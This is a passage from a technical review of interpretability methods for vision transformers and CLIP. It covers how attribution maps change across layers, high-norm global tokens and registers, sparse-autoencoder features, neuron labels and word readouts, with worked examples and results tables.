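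Visual-TCAV mainly tests the accuracy of its attributions on networks trained on photos of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with letter tags on between 0% and 100% of the images. If a network's accuracy collapsed when the images had the wrong tags, it must have relied on the tags. The attributions followed this pattern well, but the test covered only the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't validate the comparison between layers.

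In CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki average each channel's activations at several depths of an image classifier, and train a small additional network to turn these averages into CLIP's vector for the same image. The dot product of the network's output and a text vector gives a score for a concept such as "yellow". Applying Grad-CAM to that score produces one map per layer.

To choose among the maps, the method masks a layer's 20 most important channels one at a time and records how far the concept score falls. It then uses the map from the layer with the largest effect. The concept's contribution, which can be measured at any layer, is found by recording how the same masking changes the classifier's own score. In one example, a ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. Masking the yellow regions of the photo corrected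 the prediction.

Kuroki and Yamasaki also recorded which of ResNet50's four groups of layers supplied the map with the best NRA. Colours depended on the lower groups, while objects, parts and materials depended on the third and fourth. Because the maps were judged against human outlines, this is evidence about where a concept is easiest to locate. Choosing by masking has a different weakness, because it depends on what the additional network learned to use, and the classifier itself may use other layers for the same concept. For contributions, Kuroki and Yamasaki had no ground truth and relied on examples.

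Applying either comparison to a vision transformer adds another difficulty. De Santis and colleagues left transformers to future work because attention mixes the tokens, and *SAP-ViT* (2026) raises the same concern about medical images. However, Kuroki and Yamasaki tested CE-FAM on ViT-B/16 by treating its tokens as a grid, and its maps overlapped well with outlined objects.

### An example with three patches

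Suppose an image has only three patches, and each token is a single number. The object is in patch 1, and patch 3 is blank sky:

x = (4, 1, 0)

One layer moves three quarters of the content of patch 1 to patch 3:

h1 = 0.25 x1 = 1

h2 = x2 = 1

h3 = x3 + 0.75 x1 = 3

The score is h1 + h2 + h3 = 5. For a map before the layer, we multiply each x by its gradient. Raising x1 by 1 raises h1 by 0.25 and h3 by 0.75, so the gradient of x1 is 1. The gradients of x2 and x3 are also 1, so the map is (4, 1, 0). After the layer, each h has a gradient of 1, so the map is (1, 1, 3).

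| | Patch 1 (object) | Patch 2 | Patch 3 (sky) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map before the layer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Map after the layer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Before, min-max scaled | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | |
| After, min-max scaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Scaled difference | −1 | −0.25 | 1 | |
| Late map, traced back | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Both maps are correct, because gradient times input equals each feature's true contribution to the score in a linear model like this one, as *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* notes. Yet the main patch moves from the object to the sky, and the maps differ greatly on every measure. The rank correlation is −0.87, the brightest patches don't overlap, and the share of mass on the object falls from 80% to 20%.

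The layer only moved information from the object to the sky, without detecting anything new. Subtracting the maps after min-max scaling suggests instead that a concept appeared in the sky and vanished from the object. It also shows a loss in patch 2, whose contribution stayed at 1. Without scaling, the difference is (−3, 0, 3), which is right about patch 2 but still places new evidence in the sky.

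Tracing the late map back through the layer removes the illusion. Patch 3's value of 3 after the layer came entirely from patch 1, so it goes back there. Adding the 1 that stayed in patch 1 gives 4, so the traced map is (4, 1, 0) again. Real layers more often copy information than move it, because the residual connection keeps the old token. The effect on the map can be the same if later layers use the copy and ignore the original.

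A concept can also form between two layers without changing the map. Suppose patch 1 holds two numbers, 2 for fur and 2 for pointed ears, and a layer adds them to form a single "dog" number of 4 in the same patch, which is a simple version of a concept. If the score equals that number, patch 1 has a value of 4 in both the early map and the late one.

If the values of a final-score map add up to the same score at every layer, the map can change between layers only by redistributing that total among the positions. This redistribution may accompany the formation of a concept, but either can happen without the other.

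### Rival causes and their controls

A difference between an early map and a late one has at least four possible causes. A concept may have formed, information may have moved, the scale of the gradients may have changed, or the text vector may fit one layer better than the other.

If an early map and a late one differ because the concept "dog" forms between layers 4 and 8 of 12, disabling those layers should lower the score for "dog" on photos of dogs by more than disabling the same number of layers elsewhere. It should also lower that score more than the scores for concepts that form at other depths. A further control is to compare the maps for two photos that differ only in whether a dog is present. If the map changes between layers 4 and 8 in the same way for both photos, the change isn't specific to dogs.

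An early map and a late one may differ because information moved between tokens. To check this, we can trace the late map back, as in the example. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows that this works for a single attention step, because we can divide the step's weighted sum exactly among the tokens that supplied it. Over several layers, MLPs and normalisation make the tracing approximate. If the traced map matches the early one, movement is enough to explain the difference. A mismatch may be due to an error in the tracing.

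**The gradient scale changed.** The raw values at each layer should add up to the score, or to a known difference in scores. *HiLRP* strictly requires this of its maps and calls it conservation. *HiLRP* also extended an older method to five vision transformers whose grids shrink with depth, and the total either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero can still peak on the object. Checking the totals would reveal this problem, but measuring how well the map overlaps the object's outline would not. The three-patch maps pass the check perfectly, though, so correct totals don't show that the positions are comparable.

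**The text vector fits one layer better.** This applies to intermediate-score maps such as LeGrad's. One control is to replace the text vector with a direction computed from that layer's own representations. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds such directions for colours and shapes. For "red", it averages the model's representations of red objects and subtracts the average over all objects. If an early map improves sharply with such a direction, the layer already held the information and the text vector was a poor match.

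*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* still links tokens to words, but uses a separate translation for each layer. It measures how small changes in a layer's tokens affect the language model's final state, then averages these effects over many examples to get one matrix per layer. The matrix converts the layer's tokens into a form that can be decoded with the model's output vocabulary. It also subtracts the average state for ordinary photos, because without this step the same uninformative words ranked near the top for different images. The translation is linear, so it may fit early layers less well because more non-linear processing follows them.

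Prompts for absent objects test whether a map depends on the prompt at all. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, made maps for the ImageNet photos from LeGrad's first localisation test, with the correct prompt and with prompts for objects that weren't there. For a CLIP model, the overlap with outlined objects (mIoU) was:

| Method | Object present | Object absent |
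|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.7% | 40.9% |
| CheferCAM | 48.7% | 44.9% |

CheferCAM's maps were nearly as good at outlining the object when the prompt named something else. Bilgiç and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the text vectors. Across all pairs of ImageNet classes, the average cosine between the vectors was 0.59, and no pair had a cosine of zero. If θ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", then

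t_cat = cos θ · t_dog + remainder

For any method that is linear in the text vector, the "cat" map for a photo of a dog therefore contains the "dog" map multiplied by cos θ. If the cosine were 0.59 and the remainder negligible, the "cat" map would be 59% as strong as the "dog" map, and min-max scaling would make the two identical. This is only approximately true for LeGrad and CheferCAM, because they set negative values to zero.

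Shared directions are probably not the whole explanation. Bilgiç and colleagues edited each prompt's vector to remove the directions it shared with related concepts. For LeGrad on CLIP, this raised the overlap for objects in the image by 2.7 points but lowered it for absent objects by only 0.1.

A researcher can apply the control between layers by subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map at each layer, using raw values. For a linear method, the result is the map for the vector t_dog − t_cat, so whatever the two prompts share cancels out. If the "dog" map changes greatly between layers 2 and 10 of 12 but the difference map doesn't, the change has little to do with dogs in particular. An unrelated prompt such as "bus" also helps, because early layers might separate animals from vehicles before they separate dogs from cats.

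## Why deep patch tokens stop describing their own patch

A heatmap puts the value of token 57 on square 57 of the image at every layer, even though each attention step mixes in information from other tokens. In the three-patch example, a single step moved the brightest spot from the object to the sky. How strong this effect is in a trained encoder depends on the model and the depth.

### Background tokens with very long vectors

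In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in large vision transformers have a much higher norm (vector length) than the rest. These tokens mostly sit on uninformative background, and [CLS] attends to them strongly. According to *Beyond Semantics* (2026), the original tests showed that high-norm tokens were poor at predicting their own position or pixels, but that one alone was better than an ordinary token for classifying the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches as global tokens, which store information about the whole image.

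"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any image patch. The model can store its global information in them, and they never appear in the heatmap because they have no position in the grid.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more models. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm and trained linear models on the encoder's output tokens. The table compares a CLIP-type model, OpenCLIP-B, with DINOv2-G, a large model trained on images without captions.

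| Test | OpenCLIP-B, ordinary | OpenCLIP-B, high-norm | DINOv2-G, ordinary | DINOv2-G, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position recovered | 6.8% | 8.2% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Average position error, in patches | 3.9 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 573 | 984 | 337 | 926 |
| Image classified from one token | 59.2% | 69.5% | 50.0% | 68.3% |

DINOv2-G fits the original account on every row. OpenCLIP-B fits it on only three rows, because a classifier predicted the exact position of its high-norm tokens slightly more often than that of ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens may recur at certain positions, which the classifier could learn to guess. Its average error on them was still larger than the 5.35 patches expected from always guessing the centre of the grid.

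The ordinary tokens of OpenCLIP-B matter more for heatmaps. One of them, picked at random, was enough to identify the right class out of 1,000 for 59.2% of the images, compared with 75.8% for [CLS]. Some of those patches lay on the object, but probably too few to explain the full 59.2%, so information about the whole image has probably spread well beyond the top 2% of tokens.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also corrected two parts of the original account. High-norm tokens occur in small models too, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Bright spots in an attention map don't always correspond to high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-L, some of the brightest spots had ordinary norms, whereas *SinkPruner* (2026) found that bright spots and high norms coincided in its examples.

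### How global information gets into a patch

Patches can attend to [CLS], and Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that this helps create the global tokens. They followed the tokens of 100 photos through DINOv2-L/14 and picked out "rogue" patches, which contain only background but got more of [CLS]'s attention in the last layer than any patch on an object. These patches began to attend heavily to [CLS] around layers 13 to 15 of 24, with an average weight of up to 0.40. Their norms rose sharply only later, around layer 17, and [CLS] began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

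The order alone doesn't prove that one change caused the next. The researchers therefore capped the weight any patch could give to [CLS] at every layer and shared the excess among the other tokens. They measured the norms after layer 23 of 24 and the attention in layer 24.

| Cap on patch-to-[CLS] weight | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of other background | Share of [CLS] attention on rogue patches |
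|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 24.7% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 13.9% |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 11.5% |

The steady decline is good evidence that reading from [CLS] contributes to the large norms. It isn't the only cause, because the rogue patches' norms were still more than twice their neighbours' when patches couldn't read from [CLS]. Patches can also pass global information to one another.

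The 28.6% figure is for DINOv2-L, and CLIP's share could be quite different. Ma and colleagues report broadly similar trends in OpenCLIP-L/14. Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's [CLS] attention too concentrated to use as weights in Grad-ECLIP.

A simplified model shows how quickly repeated reading from [CLS] could make patches alike. It leaves out the MLPs, normalisation and learned projections, and assumes that attention returns [CLS]'s own vector to it, so [CLS] doubles at each layer. If h_i is patch i, h_C is [CLS] and a stands for the attention weights, then

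h_i′ = h_i + a_iC h_C + Σ_j a_ij h_j

h_C′ = 2 h_C

The weights sum to one, so subtracting the second line from the first gives

h_i′ − h_C′ = (h_i − h_C) + Σ_j a_ij (h_j − h_C)

Suppose every patch gives [CLS] a weight of at least ε. The weights in the last sum then total at most 1 − ε, so the largest distance between a patch and [CLS] grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε. Since the length of [CLS] doubles, the ratio of this distance to that length is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 at each layer. After ten layers, at most 60% of the ratio remains if ε = 0.1, and at most 11% if ε = 0.4. All patches follow the same rule in this model, so it doesn't explain why only some become rogue or why their norms grow.

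### Removing the artefact without retraining

If patch tokens pick up global information from [CLS], blocking that flow at inference should make them describe their own patches better. Ma and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. To measure the effect, they matched each patch token with the names of possible classes and compared the resulting regions with outlined objects. On PASCAL VOC 2012, blocking the flow raised mIoU from 33.4% to 40.5% without changing the weights. An earlier method, test-time registers, finds the few MLP neurons that cause the large norms and moves their activity to an added token. It reached 35.1%.

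Ma and colleagues got better results by changing the effect of the weights. They used 500 images to find directions that regularly dominate [CLS]'s values in the attention step. Subtracting those directions from the patches' values raised mIoU to 43.0%. Retraining the encoder with a penalty on unusually heavy attention to [CLS] raised mIoU to 45.1%.

Registers don't necessarily make attention maps better localised. When the researchers turned DINOv2's last-layer attention maps into outlines, the largest model, ViT-g/14, scored 61.4% when trained with registers and 47.4% without them. For ViT-L/14, registers lowered the score from 55.2% to 52.0%, whereas closing the route from [CLS] raised it to 59.3%.

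### The switch at layer 33 of Perception Encoder

In some models, attention abruptly stops being local. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a 50-layer vision encoder to match images and videos with text, much as CLIP does. Their visualisations show patches attending mainly to their surroundings up to layer 32. At layer 33, several background tokens became global tokens, which every token attended to from then on.

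The researchers then froze the encoder and tested each layer's tokens on several tasks. Tracking an object through a video worked best at about layers 30 to 32. Detecting objects and estimating depth worked best at about layer 40, and answering questions about images at layer 47.

The tracking test matched tokens between video frames by similarity, with no trained component, so it depended on each token representing its own square. For detection, Bolya and colleagues trained another network on top of the tokens, which could learn to combine them and use the global ones. This explains why detection could keep improving for several layers after tracking began to decline.

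An attribution map is more like the tracking test, because it puts each token's value on its original square and has no trained network to correct for mixing. Therefore, the map at layer 40 of 50 could look worse than the one at layer 32, even though the layer 40 tokens are more useful for finding objects.

The depth of the switch varies between models. In smaller 24-layer models, Bolya and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's [CLS] output with attention pooling moved the best layer for detection deeper. Further training with a language model made the encoder's last layer the best for every type of language task they tried, including locating objects. The decline towards the end comes from the training objective, and different training can reverse it.

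### What the measurements by depth show

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether a token still encodes its patch's position in the image. For each layer of two encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 and InternViT, they trained a linear classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photos to predict a token's row and column, then tested it on 10,000. Position was easy to recover in the early layers and had largely vanished by the last ones, although a language model that receives the tokens can rebuild it.

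However, a token can lose information about its patch's position and still describe the patch's content. It might represent striped fur without encoding that the patch is at row 5, column 9. A second experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggests that much local content survives. They used LLaVA-1.5 7B, which passes CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and replaced some of these tokens with an average token before the language model received them.

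| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% |
| High-norm tokens | 1% | 59.5% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% |
| Tokens on the object | 8% | 19.4% |

Most of the information LLaVA needed to name an object was still in the tokens at the object's own patches, and it could do without the high-norm tokens. CLIP's score may depend on them more, because it is computed from [CLS], which attends to them strongly.

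Other studies compare the tokens with one another. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) divided the grid into 4 × 4 blocks and measured the cosine similarity of tokens within and between blocks. In early layers, tokens from the same block were more alike than tokens from different blocks. This contrast was strong around layers 7 to 9, then shrank until the blocks were almost indistinguishable by layer 23. When they sorted the tokens into 16 clusters, the clusters matched compact regions of the image best near layer 7.

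They also computed the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the tokens occupy. If σ_j are the singular values of the matrix of tokens, scaled to sum to one, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ_j σ_j ln σ_j )

Two values of 0.5 give an effective rank of 2, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, because one direction dominates. The effective rank stayed high through the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply. Some of that drop could come from the global tokens alone, since a few very long vectors can dominate the singular values even if the other tokens are as varied as before. This affects the cosine results less because cosines ignore length, but cosines would also rise if every token gained the same constant component.

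In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2026) tested how well the similarity of two patch tokens predicts whether the patches show the same kind of thing, which is closer to what a heatmap needs. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the prediction improved through the early layers and got sharply worse in layers 10 and 11 of 12. In ViT-L/14, it declined over layers 17 to 23 of 24. Meanwhile, the tokens' match with the correct class names kept improving slightly. In *Nüwa*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar peak in the middle of the encoder when they measured how well the tokens most similar to an object's central token cover that object.

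Zhou and colleagues also found that CLIP's global tokens are nearly identical, with cosine similarity above 0.98 across positions, layers and even different images. They suggested that these tokens act mainly as a constant offset. That seems to conflict with the classification results for OpenCLIP-B, where 69.5% of the images were classified correctly from one high-norm token. Both findings could hold if a few very large channels are the same in every image and the smaller ones vary. A method such as input × gradient could then highlight a global token mainly because of the constant channels, which contain no evidence about the photo.

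In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kravets, Li and colleagues report the largest gap between encoders. They passed patch tokens to a language model, Gemma-2-2B, and decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. When a feature's label matched an object in the photo, they checked whether the token that activated the feature most strongly was inside the object's bounding box. It was in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2 and 70.2% with I-JEPA, both trained without captions, but only 20.1% with CLIP.

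The test looks only at the most active token for each feature, so one global token could cause failures for several features even if the tokens on the object also respond. CLIP's score of 20.1% therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of its tokens are out of place. The score also partly reflects how the language model processes the tokens, since it rose when Kravets and colleagues used larger language models, most noticeably Gemma-2-9B. DINOv2 still scored well above CLIP in every combination they tried.

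### Why researchers alter CLIP's last layer

CLIP's training shapes the patches' keys and values in the last layer because [CLS] attends to them, even though the loss does not use the patch tokens that layer outputs. Attention adds a weighted sum of the values to [CLS], which is then compared with text, so the values tend to match text better than one might expect.

The rest of the last layer obscures this. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LoCo*, explain that its query-key attention mixes different regions, and that its residual connection and MLP carry further global context into the patch tokens. Several methods for outlining objects with CLIP change these parts without any training:

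| Version | How patches choose what to attend to | Residual connection and MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Queries compared with keys | Kept |
| SCLIP | Queries with queries, and keys with keys | Kept |
| ClearCLIP | Vectors of the same kind with each other | Dropped |

Queries and keys come from different projections, so a patch of fur doesn't necessarily match itself or other fur. Comparing queries with queries usually gives high weights to the patch itself and to patches with similar content, which keeps the mixing mostly within one object. ClearCLIP also drops the old token and the MLP's addition, leaving only the values that this attention collects. SC-CLIP corrects the last layer's features using token similarity from intermediate layers, where regions are still distinct, and combines features from several depths. It can also repair the anomalous tokens, a step that Li and colleagues left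 out to save time.

A cleaner map from such a method describes an altered computation rather than CLIP's original one. Li and colleagues' version changes only the patch tokens, so [CLS] and CLIP's image-text score stay the same. The map shows how well the altered tokens match "dog", a comparison that CLIP doesn't make when it scores the photo. Blocking attention to [CLS] in every layer can also change the score, because later layers take the altered patch tokens as input. An encoder trained with registers is a different network, so a map from it describes that network.

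These changes are reasonable for outlining an object in an image. To use the altered model to explain the original, a researcher would at least need to check that both give the same scores, and even then the altered model might compute them differently.

### Reading a diffuse or displaced late map

Suppose the final-score map for "dog" at layer 10 of 12 is brightest on a patch of sky. If the map is faithful, CLIP's score depends on the token at that position, but the sky may be irrelevant. Blurring that patch in the photo and rerunning the model would test this. If the score barely changes, the token's useful content probably came from elsewhere. Replacing the token at layer 10 with its average over many photos would show whether it holds anything specific to this photo. If the score stays about the same, that suggests the token acts as a constant offset.

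A diffuse map is also poor evidence that the model has failed to recognise the dog. In Perception Encoder, detection kept improving for several layers after attention stopped being local, and in CLIP the tokens matched class names slightly better even as they became harder to tell apart. The map indicates that the evidence at this depth isn't confined to a few patches. This makes the raw tokens less useful for tracking or outlining the dog, but it is little evidence of whether the score for "dog" is well founded.

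The usual decline is also a baseline for comparing layers. In ViT-B/16, patches in general become harder to distinguish between layers 9 and 11 of 12, so if a "dog" map loses its shape there, that change alone is little evidence of anything specific to dogs.

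## Where concepts form according to evidence other than heatmaps

Other methods look for concepts in neurons, learned features, or words decoded from the tokens. Some also alter the tokens and record what happens to the output.

Results from methods other than heatmaps support three different claims. The weakest is that a concept can be decoded at a layer, meaning that the tokens contain enough information to identify it. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to compute its score or answer. The third is that the information is located in the tokens of particular patches.

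The raw pixels already contain all the information the encoder gets about the dog, so a powerful enough decoder could find "dog" before layer 1. We therefore also require the decoder to be simple, and count a concept as formed when it can be found by, for example, reading a single neuron or a single direction in the token's vector space.

| Evidence | What "the concept is present at layer l" means | Claims it can support |
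|---|---|---|
| Labelled neurons | The images that most activate a neuron match the concept's name | Decoded |
| Sparse autoencoders | A learned feature that responds to the concept is active | Decoded and located, and used if removing the feature changes the output |
| Readouts | The concept's name ranks high when tokens are translated into words | Decoded, and located if each patch is read separately |
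| Synthesised images | An image can be built whose tokens match the vector of the concept's name | Images and text aligned |
| Concept injection | Adding the concept's direction makes the model report the concept | Later layers can use it |
| Circuits | Features that stand for the concept contribute to the score through later features | Used, if disrupting them lowers the score |

### Labelled neurons

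Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP in every layer of four 12-layer vision transformers. The models were CLIP, DINOv2, a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, needs a set of images and a list of words. The researchers used 113,305 images and 20,000 common English words. For each neuron k, the method finds the set B_k of images that activate it most, uses CLIP to compare the images with the words, and picks the word c with the highest value of

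similarity = log E[p(c | B_k)] − λ log p(c)

The first term is high if the word fits the neuron's top images. The second penalises words that fit almost any image.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose similarity was above the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 per layer. In all four models, colours were the main category in layer 1 of 12 and had almost disappeared by layer 12. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. Concepts appeared in a similar order in ResNet50, a convolutional network. Its early layers can combine information only within a small area, whereas a vision transformer can combine distant patches from layer 1, so the transformer's architecture doesn't force it to start with simple features.

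The number of different labels also grew, from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. Neurons in early layers often shared a label. In the ImageNet-21k classifier, for example, 19 neurons in layer 1 were labelled "green". Part of the growth in labels probably comes from the vocabulary, because a layer of colour neurons has fewer possible labels than a layer of object neurons. Of the 1,450 words used as labels, 45 were colours and 449 were objects and machines.

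The decline in colour neurons suggests that late MLPs add little new information about colour, because an MLP's output is only what the layer adds to the tokens. The encoder still retains colour information, since the colour head that Gandelsman and colleagues found in layer 23 of 24 in ViT-L/14 must receive it.

The labels are also approximate. In an earlier user study that Dorszewski and colleagues cite, about 55% to 80% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions fitted their neurons. A concept spread over many neurons would get no label. Dorszewski and colleagues did not disable the labelled neurons, so their study shows which concepts can be decoded at each depth but not whether the models use them.

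### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by describing each token with a much larger set of features. Leaving out constant terms, it turns a token z into feature activations f and then rebuilds the token:

f = ReLU(W_E z)

ẑ = W_D f

Training minimises |ẑ − z|² + λ Σ |f_s|, where the sum runs over all features s. The first term keeps the reconstruction ẑ close to the token z, and the second pushes most activations f_s to zero. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

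Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE on the tokens that leave layer 11 of 12 in CLIP ViT-B/16. PatchSAE has 49,152 features and processes each token separately, so every feature has its own 14 × 14 map. One feature was active on the hen in two photos with very different styles, and another responded to the written word "MILK".

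An attribution map supports the claim that a concept is located in certain tokens, but a token may describe something outside its own patch. When Kravets and colleagues tested this in CLIP, the most active token for a feature was usually outside the matching object, though they decoded the features inside a language model.

To test whether CLIP uses the features, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's tokens with PatchSAE's copies and ran layer 12 on them. Accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% with the original tokens, 64.82% with the copies and 0.1% with every feature switched off. Switching off the features most often active for each class sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large. Keeping only a class's top features also worked well, but this result is partly circular if the photo's true class determines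 which features to keep.

The test shows that layer 12 uses class-related features in the tokens it receives from layer 11. It can't show where those features formed, because earlier layers may have produced them and the residual connections may have carried them forward.

PatchSAE also gives an example of concepts that are present but poorly used. MaPLe adapts CLIP to a new task by adding learned tokens to its text and vision encoders without changing the original weights. On a dataset of flower species, it raised accuracy on the training classes from 56.3% to 88.1%. Yet CLIP's most active features for each class hardly changed. On average, 10.81 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active because of it. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changes how existing concepts map to classes. Satellite photos were an exception,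 with 4.1 newly active features per class.

### Autoencoders at several depths

Comparing depths requires a separate autoencoder for each layer. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained six on CLIP ViT-L/14, at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of 24 (numbered 2 to 22 in the paper, which counts from zero). Early features responded to colours, simple textures and positions, middle ones to objects, and late ones to whole scenes and events. This order matches the neuron labels, but the researchers identified it by inspecting examples rather than counting features.

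The researchers then altered features at layer 19 of 24 in LLaVA-Next-8B, a model that passes CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. The model's caption for an underwater photo covered four topics. Switching off the group of features linked to one topic removed that part of the caption and left the rest intact.

Another photo showed a cup on a gloved hand. Features for gloves were active, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". When shown the duck-rabbit illusion, the model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. Switching off the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones made the model describe a rabbit. In both cases, an autoencoder could decode a concept that didn't determine the model's original answer.

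These are selected examples with no reported comparison against random features. In another case, the answer changed only after the researchers removed features in two rounds. All the interventions were at layer 19 of 24, so they don't show whether the same concepts were already usable at layer 11.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released autoencoders for all 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, including sets trained only on the [CLS] token. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features, and the table shows what share of them are live (ever activate). The standard version uses a penalty to keep the number of active features low, while the other version allows exactly 64 per token.

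| Layer (of 12) | Live [CLS] features, standard | Live [CLS] features, 64 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| 7 | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| 9 | 82.1% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The penalty differed between layers, which could have distorted the standard version. But the version with 64 active features rises just as steeply after layer 4, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. That version's high value at layer 1 has no obvious explanation.

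The [CLS] token starts out identical for every image, so an autoencoder needs few features to describe it in the early layers. The steep rise in the number of live features between layers 7 and 10 of 12 suggests that most of the varied information about the image reaches [CLS] in those layers, though the patch tokens may have contained it much earlier. A live feature can also respond to more than one concept. Joseph and colleagues report that features often still did so in the autoencoder versions with a fixed number of active features.

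They also describe the opposite trend in patch tokens, with fewer live features in deeper layers as information moves to [CLS]. This is weak evidence that concepts leave the patches, because the figures are irregular. The share of live features was 45% at layer 2 of 12, 100% at layer 11 and 56% at layer 12, and the penalty was hundreds of times stronger at layer 11 than at layer 12.

### Reading words from encoder tokens

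Readouts translate a layer's tokens into words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* does this with a matrix for each layer. Unlike a separately trained classifier, the matrix depends on the model's own later layers, so a readable concept has at least some connection to how the model would use it.

The paper applied the method to single patches at layers 18 and 25 of the 27-layer encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B. For a kitchen scene and a desk scene, it coloured each patch by its best-scoring word from a short list. At layer 18, several objects were recognisable, but many patches had no readable name. At layer 25, more patches had readable names, and the layout of the objects was clearer. The patches on a potted plant changed from "cup" to "plant". Colour words also appeared in the right places, with "yellow" on a banana and "red" on an apple, while words for materials were more scattered.

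These maps are direct evidence that concepts can be decoded from particular patches late in the encoder. They cover only two scenes, and the short lists limited which labels a patch could receive. The label may have changed from "cup" to "plant" because the encoder corrected a vague early representation. The matrix for layer 25 may also be more accurate, because only two encoder layers follow it, compared with nine for the earlier layer.

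Averaged over whole images, object names stayed about as readable through the network connecting the encoder to the language model as at the end of the encoder. They became harder to read in the first language-model layers, then easier again. A concept can therefore become less readable without the model losing it, since later layers couldn't recover information that had disappeared from every token.

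To test whether the model uses the concepts it reads, the paper altered the language model's layers rather than the encoder's. Shown the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, Qwen3-VL-8B answered Ottawa. Its answer changed to Canberra when the components for "Canada" were replaced with those for "Australia".

In a second test on flags, the researchers checked whether the country components were sufficient for the correct answer and whether they were necessary. To test sufficiency, they gave the model a plain grey image and inserted the country components from the run with the real flag. With the largest set of components, this restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases, so the components were usually sufficient. To test necessity, they kept the real flag and replaced its country components with those from the grey image. If this made the answer wrong, the components were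 necessary. The components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, which suggests that the model usually had other routes to the answer. Similarly, removing "dog" at one layer of a vision encoder may have little effect if the information also travels by another route.

### The dispute over early alignment

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* reports that images and text align at layer 1, and contrasts this with work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025) and Neo and colleagues (2025), which placed alignment in middle or late layers. All three studies measured layers of the language model, not the vision encoder. In Gemma 3 4B, the paper's main model, the image passes through the entire vision encoder before it reaches the first of the language model's 34 layers. The encoder may already have formed the concept "dog" by then, so the result doesn't show that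 the concept forms early in the encoder.

The two sides also measured different things. According to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Neo and colleagues translated image tokens into words using the steps that the language model applies after its last layer. This method tends to favour late layers, for the same reason that a prompt's vector may not suit layer 3 of 12 in CLIP. Venhoff and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on text to image tokens, and measured how accurate and how sparse the results were. This tests whether image tokens in general resemble text tokens, but does not follow any particular concept.

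The paper on early alignment instead builds an image for each concept:

1. Take the language model's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer, and subtract the average vector of 100 other words.
2. Start from a grey image and adjust it over 600 steps so that its tokens at that layer point in the same direction as the word's vector.
3. Ask another model, GPT-5, what the image shows.

Random shifts and noise during the second step discourage patterns that work only on Gemma. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the vector for the word "Jupiter" must correspond to something that looks like Jupiter.

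At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition fell sharply for most categories at layers 15 and 20. The paper tested only animals in another model, InternVL 3 8B, and found no such drop there, so the drop may come from how the method interacts with Gemma.

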